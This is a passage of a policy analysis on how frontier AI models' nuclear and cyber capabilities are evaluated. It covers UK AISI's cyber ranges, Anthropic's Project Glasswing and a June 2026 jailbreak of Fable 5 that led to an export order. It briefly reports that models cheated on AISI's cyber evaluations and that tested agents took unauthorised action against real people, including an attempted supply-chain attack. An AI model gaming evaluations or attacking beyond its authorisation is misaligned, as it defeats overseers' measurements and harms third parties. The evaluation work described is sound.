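Anthropic published error rates for its classifier but not what the NNSA had learned about Claude. Outsiders do not know how many questions the agency asked, how many dangerous answers it received, or whether newer models did better than older ones. They cannot infer much from Anthropic's continued releases, because the tests were voluntary and the company could release a model whatever the agency found. Beyond nuclear weapons, the White House's 2026 framework for testing frontier models is also confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results.

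Publishing a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge would do the damage the test was meant to prevent. This justifies keeping the questions and answers secret, but not everything else. The NNSA could publish the number of questions, the dates and versions of the models, and how often two experts agreed when they marked the same answer separately. It could also have some of the marking repeated by a second laboratory or by Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and cleared experts. Outsiders still could not check a particular answer, but they could see whether the agency had done the work carefully.

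### Whether a model has any secrets to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. She described Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help someone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre, according to the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

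She is right that a model cannot recite a document it has never seen, but it might work out part of the contents. Weapons designers derived their secrets from physics and experiments, and a model that is good at physics might repeat some of the reasoning, though not the experiments. It might also combine scattered public facts that are harmless separately, or find the mistake in a user's calculation. These all become more likely as models get better at science, so a reassuring result for Claude 3 Sonnet would be weak evidence about the models of 2026.

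Khlaaf's argument is also a reason to run the test. She and Anthropic disagree about whether a model trained on public data can produce dangerous nuclear information, and only someone who knows the secrets can check. If the NNSA has found nothing beyond what is in public libraries, saying so would help. But if it announced that Claude had got something secret right, attackers would know where to look.

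The classifier has some value even if Claude's answers are poor, because it looks for conversations that suggest someone is trying to develop a weapon, and a company may want to know about that person.

### What a private company gains

Another objection is that the arrangement brings a private company close to some of the government's most dangerous secrets. By Anthropic's account, the NNSA gave it a list that its staff could legally see and kept the rest. That offers real protection, but the list still reveals what officials worry about, and the classifier contains some of the same information. An attacker who could see which messages set off the classifier might learn which subjects matter. Anthropic can reduce this danger by silently flagging conversations for review. Blocking them immediately would stop the attacker sooner but would also show which messages set off the classifier.

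Anthropic also has commercial reasons to be close to the government. Axios reported in November 2024 that AI companies were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had formed a partnership with Palantir and Amazon Web Services the previous week. An agency may be slower to criticise a supplier it depends on. Keeping the testers separate from the officials who buy AI would reduce this risk, and might also protect the tests when a contract dispute becomes political.

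### The window when material is scarce

For most countries, and for any terrorist group, getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium is much harder than designing a nuclear weapon. Between 1964 and 1967, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no access to secret data to design a bomb, but not to obtain the material for it. They arrived at a credible design using public sources.

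Access to a capable model therefore does not give a country the weapon. Suppose a country needs six years to produce enough material and two years to design a bomb, and can do both at once. If AI halves the design time, the country still needs six years. Now suppose another country already has the material and needs 12 months to turn it into a weapon. If AI cuts this to eight months, other governments lose a third of the time they had to notice and respond. A nuclear evaluation matters most for countries that already have the material, or for groups that have stolen it.

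The classifier is unlikely to stop either of them for long. It works only on conversations that pass through Anthropic's computers, and anyone can run an open-weight model without it. About 16 months passed between the first NNSA tests and the announcement of the classifier. If open models lag about as far behind in nuclear physics as they do in general and cyber tests, they had time to catch up with Claude 3 Sonnet well before the classifier was ready. The classifier could still help prevent misuse of newer Claude models.

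The most important defences were in place long before the window opened. Governments guard nuclear material, restrict exports of the equipment for making it, and send inspectors to look for secret plants. They could use test results to decide where to strengthen these controls. For instance, if a model's answer listed an ordinary industrial part as a substitute for a restricted one, officials could restrict that part too, probably long before anyone had built a plant with it.

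The most alarming discovery would be that AI made fissile material easier to produce or the plant that produces it easier to hide. Evaluators should therefore test models on production and concealment as well as on weapon design. They should also assess radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as a separate case. Those weapons would do far less damage, but hospitals and factories already hold suitable material, so it is much easier to obtain.

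## Cyberattack: the UK institute's simulated networks

A cyberattack doesn't require uranium or a laboratory, so evaluators can have a model attempt most of one and see whether it succeeds. UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has repeatedly had to replace its tests as models became too capable for them.

### From single tasks to a whole network

UK AISI's simplest tests are *capture-the-flag* tasks, a format from hacking competitions. The model has to exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". UK AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 to compare models over time. Of those 70, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

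DSIT, the department that runs the institute, said in its press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models' success on apprentice tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025. A model completed an expert task for the first time that year. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that by April 2026 the model was succeeding on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time.

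Each task tests one skill, but real intruders have to link dozens of steps across many machines, often over days or weeks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also criticised the public versions of these tasks as unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. The institute therefore began building its own cyber ranges.

### "The Last Ones"

The best known of these networks is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

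The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from outside. The evaluators explicitly tell it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They score each run by how many of the 32 steps the model completes, and count it as a full success only if the model completes them all.

The range has no live defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. The designers also built in a chain of weaknesses that leads to full control.

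In the April 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. UK AISI then received a newer *checkpoint* of Mythos Preview, a version from later in its development. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint had finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

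| Model | Complete takeovers in ten runs | True success rates compatible with the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 | 26 to 88% |

The intervals are wide because ten runs are very few. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability *p* of success, the probability of exactly *k* successes is

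P(k) = C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed exactly three times in ten only about 27 per cent of the time. A model with a 10 per cent rate would still get three or more successes about 7 per cent of the time, and a model with a 60 per cent rate would get three or fewer about 5 per cent of the time.

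Even the improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and achieved nine successes between them, their scores would differ by three or more about 37 per cent of the time. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of progress. It concerns *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. The newer version finished it three times out of ten, while the earlier one never did.

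More runs would narrow the interval considerably. With 30 successes in 100 runs, it would be 21 to 40 per cent. A run with Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500, which a government can easily afford.

For some decisions, though, ten runs are enough. A single genuine success proves that the model can take over this network at least sometimes, and an attacker may have many targets. The attacker would have to try three similar networks for a 90 per cent chance of at least one takeover if the true success rate were 65 per cent, and 32 if it were 7 per cent. If each attempt costs little, the attack is worth trying at either rate.

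By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. "The Last Ones" was therefore nearly useless for comparing the best models. That month, AISI also reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure, so evaluators have to read what it did as well as count its successes.

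### Doubling times as forecasts

The institute designed a second measure to follow trends. It estimates how long a human expert would take on each of its single tasks, then calculates a model's *time horizon*, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so UK AISI would expect it to succeed on four out of five similar tasks that take an expert that long.

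Just over a third of the tasks have actual expert times, and the rest have estimates. The institute also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the allowance on the ranges, so it can compare old models with new ones. Newer models benefit more from a larger allowance, so the limit lowers their scores the most.

If horizons double every *d* months, then after *m* months

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

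In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that *d* was eight months, and in December it published a figure of roughly eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By February 2026 it estimated that *d* had been 4.7 months since late 2024. Horizons would grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

It is fair to check the institute's estimates as if they were forecasts, even though it describes its curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, because governments use trends mainly to judge what is coming. In April 2026 the British minister Liz Kendall wrote to business leaders that capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of eight, and urged them to plan for rapid growth over the next year, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

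Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either trend implied. Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview just over six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, and on every attempt it completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the trends' error, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best hacking models of its time, but the error would still be large after correcting for that.

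How far the new models were above the trends is less certain. Six long tasks are too few to establish an 80 per cent success rate, since a model that solves only 65 per cent of such tasks would still solve all six about 8 per cent of the time. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the institute could not find the task length at which the models would begin to fail. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a horizon.

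UK AISI had tested how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software engineering data from METR, an American non-profit that measures AI systems in a similar way, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. Both checks supported the estimate of the past trend, but neither could rule out a sudden break from it, so 4.1 to 5.0 months was far too narrow a range for forecasting future doubling times.

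Suppose that in November 2025 a dangerous capability was three doublings away, and a government immediately began an 18-month programme to prepare hospital networks. On the estimate that doubling takes eight months, the capability would arrive after 24 months, six months after the programme ended. On the 4.7-month estimate, it would arrive after about 14 months, four months before the programme ended. At the faster pace suggested by the models that beat both trends, it would arrive even sooner.

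The trend gave a useful warning that hacking skill was growing fast, well before any model finished "The Last Ones", but it was much less useful for predicting when one would. Partial scores on the range were another early sign, because the successor to a model that completes 16 of 32 steps may complete them all. But the steps differ in difficulty, so a model that completes half of them isn't necessarily halfway to the capability. Opus 4.6 appeared in February 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so anyone relying on partial scores had at most two months' warning.

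### Zero Energy

UK AISI had said in April that it needed harder ranges. It spent five months on one called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build the range. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, helped review the range's security. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy had strong protections and no attack route deliberately built in.

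The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

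Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

These results are more precise than those from "The Last Ones" because all the runs had the same outcome. Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least 74 per cent.

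The results also come with several qualifications. The developers' safeguards were off, and so was one of the standard Windows protections. The range's machines ran automatic security software, but no people or AI responded to the attack. UK AISI also admitted that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended, although they still had no login credentials (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The models therefore started partly inside the network. How much this helped is unclear, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed anyway. UK AISI plans to test future models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

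The institute nevertheless regards the scores as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a larger budget or a human directing the model could all raise them. This is correct for skill on this range, but the same models might do worse on a guarded network.

The Zero Energy range provided almost no advance warning, because UK AISI first used it on models that could already solve it. If the length of tasks that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will have about doubled by the time a range that takes five months to build is ready. Evaluators could design ranges for much more capable models and keep several unsolved ones in reserve. UK AISI might also have learned more by testing older models on unfinished versions of Zero Energy.

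The public warning was also late because it followed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had launched with stricter safeguards two weeks earlier, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026). UK AISI may have told the NCSC sooner, but most companies could not act on the result until they heard about it.

The NCSC expects open-weight models with similar cyber skills during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. GPT-6 Astra existed by 28 September, when UK AISI published another evaluation of it. With that lag, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between late January and late March, two to four months after the Zero Energy announcement. Most organisations could improve their patching in that time, but many would need longer to replace old systems.

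Testing such models is also risky. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust. It has since tightened the security of its tests and ran Zero Energy without an internet connection.

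### What a defence ministry can learn

UK AISI's ranges measure what a model can do alone, so they provide only indirect evidence of how much it would help an attacker. A criminal without hacking skills could gain a lot. Kendall wrote that serious attacks used to depend on a few highly skilled criminals, and that models were becoming able to do the work that required rare expertise. But an unskilled criminal still has to get into the network, avoid detection and obtain a capable model that will cooperate. Until an equally capable open-weight model appears, developers' safeguards and monitoring are a real obstacle.

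States already have expert hackers, so they gain mainly in scale. At $168 a run, $1 million would pay for nearly 6,000 attempts. In its annual review of November 2026, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI would increase the scale and efficiency of hostile operations by states and criminals. It thought AI was more likely to improve existing methods than to find entirely new vulnerabilities, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques*.

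In April 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI was not yet a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more vulnerabilities but "not finding new attacks" (Clarke, *Claude Mythos a "warning shot" about AI risks, says top cybersecurity chief*). That reason is weak, because a familiar attack that is a crime when it hits one hospital would be a national emergency if it hit 200 in one night. The original research that UK AISI observed on Zero Energy also casts some doubt on his claim that the models were not finding new attacks. By November Horne was warning that Britain would probably face AI attacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028.

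The most exposed networks are those with known weaknesses. Horne listed systems without the latest security updates, software with careless errors, and obsolete technology that nobody can update. UK AISI's results on "The Last Ones" support this, since the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access. A ministry should therefore worry about its small suppliers and local hospitals before its best-protected headquarters.

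The NCSC thinks the Zero Energy range may be more secure than many real company networks. It considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the result did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

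The biggest difference between the ranges and real networks is probably that the ranges have no defenders. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of completing a 32-step attack on an unguarded network, and defenders have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and expelling it at each step. It would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only about 19 per cent of the time, so its chance of success would fall to about 6 per cent. If defenders had only a 1 per cent chance of noticing each step, its chance of success would be about 22 per cent. These figures are invented, but the quality of a network's monitoring matters a great deal, and UK AISI's results provide no way to estimate its effect.

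Real networks differ from the ranges in other ways that could help either side. They are usually much larger, and most rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. They also have real users who make mistakes and old equipment that nobody has removed, which give an attacker more opportunities.

Evidence from other tests is mixed. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a paper on how AI could make it harder to identify hacking groups, describes an AI attacker on two ranges from a different supplier. The attacker took over an undefended company network in one session. On the harder range, which simulated two organisations that run critical infrastructure, it needed several sessions, most of which achieved only part of the goal.

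*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security testing company Irregular, covers attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but solved none at the highest level, "Elite". So although it solved UK AISI's hardest range every time, it failed against some real targets. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on only 14 to 17 per cent of challenges at the first three levels, so the newer model improved on real systems as well as on the range.

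A ministry that wants to measure its exposure should copy one of its networks, keep its usual security team on duty and let a model attack without telling the team when. The most useful result would be how long the model takes to reach something important, compared with how long the team takes to notice and expel it. A team that leaves overnight alerts until morning would have been too late to stop GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

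## Claude Mythos Preview: how the window was used in 2026

UK AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, but the model could also find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to selected defenders instead. The months that followed are the best available test of the window argument, because Anthropic recognised the danger early, announced it on a known date and tried to use the time before others caught up.

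### Access for selected defenders

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

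Anthropic attributed Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to its general ability to write code and reason about it. If that is right, other developers would probably match it by making their models better at programming, whether or not they wanted the models to hack. Anthropic expected such skills to spread soon, and it started Project Glasswing so that defenders could use the model first.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that help secure *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Starting with software makers was an efficient use of limited access, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, the repair protects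 every customer who installs it.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

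The expansion damaged US security agencies' trust in Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The *Post* reported that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. However, a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to.

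### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published one after 45, on 22 May, also under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of that increase may have come from Mozilla putting more work into the later search.

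Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' findings, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. The public record is better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's running totals from May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
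|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws that Anthropic knew maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November totals include findings from all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview. They also leave out many duplicates that Anthropic had previously counted, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains.

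Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remained. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check are false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

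Each flaw takes a lot of human work. Someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to design a patch and make sure it does not break anything else. They were already receiving many poor reports from other people using AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's side was also slow. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of the reports the firms had checked. Some of the rest were duplicates, but the company acknowledged that it lacked the capacity to report every flaw it had confirmed.

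In May Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is hard to reconcile with a patched share of 12 per cent more than five months later. The average probably includes only flaws that maintainers had already fixed, which leaves out the slowest cases. A government that used the average to plan would badly underestimate how long defenders need.

Companies repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold publicly, to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source project. These customers had paid engineers and did not need to persuade outside volunteers to act.

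Some of the flaws were also less serious than the totals suggest. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written about five months into the project, Garrity (2026) examined the ledger in which Anthropic lists its findings. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but the ledger listed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he used Anthropic's own figures.

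Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings, 94.2 per cent in November, also needs to be read with care because it includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. Five findings reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, yielded one confirmed vulnerability.

Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. Somebody else must have noticed those flaws in the meantime, and an attacker could have done the same. Defenders therefore lose warning time while a confirmed flaw waits in Anthropic's queue.

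### The order of 12 June

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. A week later it released that model's successor in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked security work useful to attackers, even if defenders might need it too. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

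Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had helped it try to defeat Fable's safeguards over thousands of hours, and that none of them had found a *universal jailbreak*, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew the release date and did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). However, the *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Both reports could be true if one part of the government was satisfied and another was not.

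Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws in response to requests its filters should have blocked. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to Herrera and Nolan. Their sources said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

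On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. A US official later said the shutdown was what Lutnick wanted, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

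### The dispute over the trigger

Anthropic disputed the danger the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

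Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that defenders normally ask. She thought the government's reaction was out of proportion. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2026), security experts also disputed that Fable gave attackers unique help, arguing that AI had been "generating working exploits at superhuman levels since last year".

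The administration considered Mythos a special case. One official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, so they were not national security threats. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

Anthropic says the technique exposed no skill unique to Mythos. The company has an interest in playing down a fault in its own product, but it named the models it tested, so others could repeat the comparison. If its results are right, Amazon's example gave attackers almost no uplift. The results don't show what else the technique might have unlocked. A technique that works on an easy flaw may also work on a hard one, and a government evaluator would need to find out whether this one does.

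It is unclear whether the government had tested this before it acted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But the official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that it needed to address the issue. Officials had only about a day between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, which was enough time to check one jailbreak quickly but hardly enough for a thorough study. They may have relied on earlier work, especially if the National Security Agency had already asked for controls.

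The legal procedure was also disputed. Kessler said that this kind of letter did not need the review by several departments that usually comes before an export licence decision. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick had relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI.

### How the restrictions ended

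Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new filter against Amazon's technique. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first changes and asked for more. Anthropic says the final filter blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The official's account and Anthropic's could both be true, since safeguards can be strong overall and still have one gap that officials want closed.

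The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

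The order was meant to protect the country from attackers, but it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders for two weeks, and from Glasswing partners abroad for longer. Defenders could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Attackers lost access only to Fable, the version with the strongest filters.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can discover it. A common scale might have reduced the confusion in June. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak added very little to existing tools, but it may have been easy to discover and repeat, so people who considered only its ease would have been much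 more worried than those who considered what it added.

OpenAI also faced a restriction, but accounts differ on when it ended. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that the administration barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model for fear of similar cyber risks, and that officials lifted the restrictions on both OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of June. But on 3 July Axios described GPT-5.6 as still "on hold", and a source said that OpenAI was discussing its release with the government every day. OpenAI's delay therefore probably lasted at least slightly longer than Anthropic's.

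### The observed length of the window

The length of this window depends on who is supposed to have caught up.

| Event | Date | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview's first result on "The Last Ones" | By May 2026 | Under 2 months |
| The public can use a successor of Mythos Preview with safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 2 months |
| An open-weight model reaches a roughly comparable level | Probably by October or November 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

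Another American company, OpenAI, caught up almost at once by UK AISI's measure, as its GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos Preview in ten runs on the simulated company network. Anthropic listed GPT-5.5 among the publicly available models in June. Anthropic therefore could not keep this level of skill exclusive for long by withholding Mythos Preview, although OpenAI's safeguards may have limited what customers could do.

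On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. GPT-5.5 is consistent with that prediction because it comes from only one company, but it shows that defenders should plan for when the first rival has such a model, rather than when the average rival does.

An open-weight model is a better marker for the end of the window because attackers can remove its safeguards. The measured lags implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November, and one probably did. The best evidence is GLM-5.3's estimated cyber skill, its Firefox exploits, and the DeepSeek model's results in the Vals test.

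None of these results compares an open-weight model with Mythos Preview across a whole attack. A better test would be to run GLM-5.3 on "The Last Ones" and check whether it takes over the network as often as Mythos Preview. Ten attempts would cost about $460 at the price UK AISI reported for GLM-5.2. The institute could run this test on every major open release and tell defenders within days if their head start had ended.

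### Who recognised the danger

Anthropic discovered and announced Mythos Preview's hacking skill. UK AISI then tested the model on its cyber ranges, which gave the public independent evidence that the danger was real. Independent evidence matters here because Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for having the most capable model. The US government's best-documented contribution came later, when CAISI and the National Security Agency tested the repairs to Fable.

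Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the June order. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, companies with early access had also warned the administration in the spring that Mythos could endanger critical infrastructure. In this case, the warnings that prompted the US government to act came mainly from businesses rather than its own evaluators.

There had been general warnings beforehand. UK AISI had published estimates of how fast AI hacking skill was growing, and Anthropic says it had warned about the trend for some time. In May 2025 Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, then both at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, co-wrote a proposal for something like Glasswing, in which developers would form small coalitions with defenders such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became launch partners eleven months later. None of these warnings included a date for the arrival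 of a model like Mythos Preview, but the proposal shows that people could choose the right defenders without one.

The June order may make future warnings less likely. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine a developer that finds a dangerous biological capability in its next model. Its executives may hesitate to tell the government if no rule requires it and the last company to announce a danger soon lost its products for almost three weeks. The government could then have less time than it needs to prepare. A fixed procedure, in which a report of danger leads to joint testing before any ban, would make reporting less risky for developers.

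### What managed access achieved

*Managed access* means giving a model only to selected users, or giving some users more freedom than others. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue in *Beyond Glasswing* that it gives defenders a useful head start. Firefox is good evidence for this, because Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a browser that updates itself on most users' computers. Leicht and Phillips-Robins likewise think a few weeks may have been enough for defenders such as Mozilla. But for open-source software, most of the known work was still unfinished after nearly seven months.

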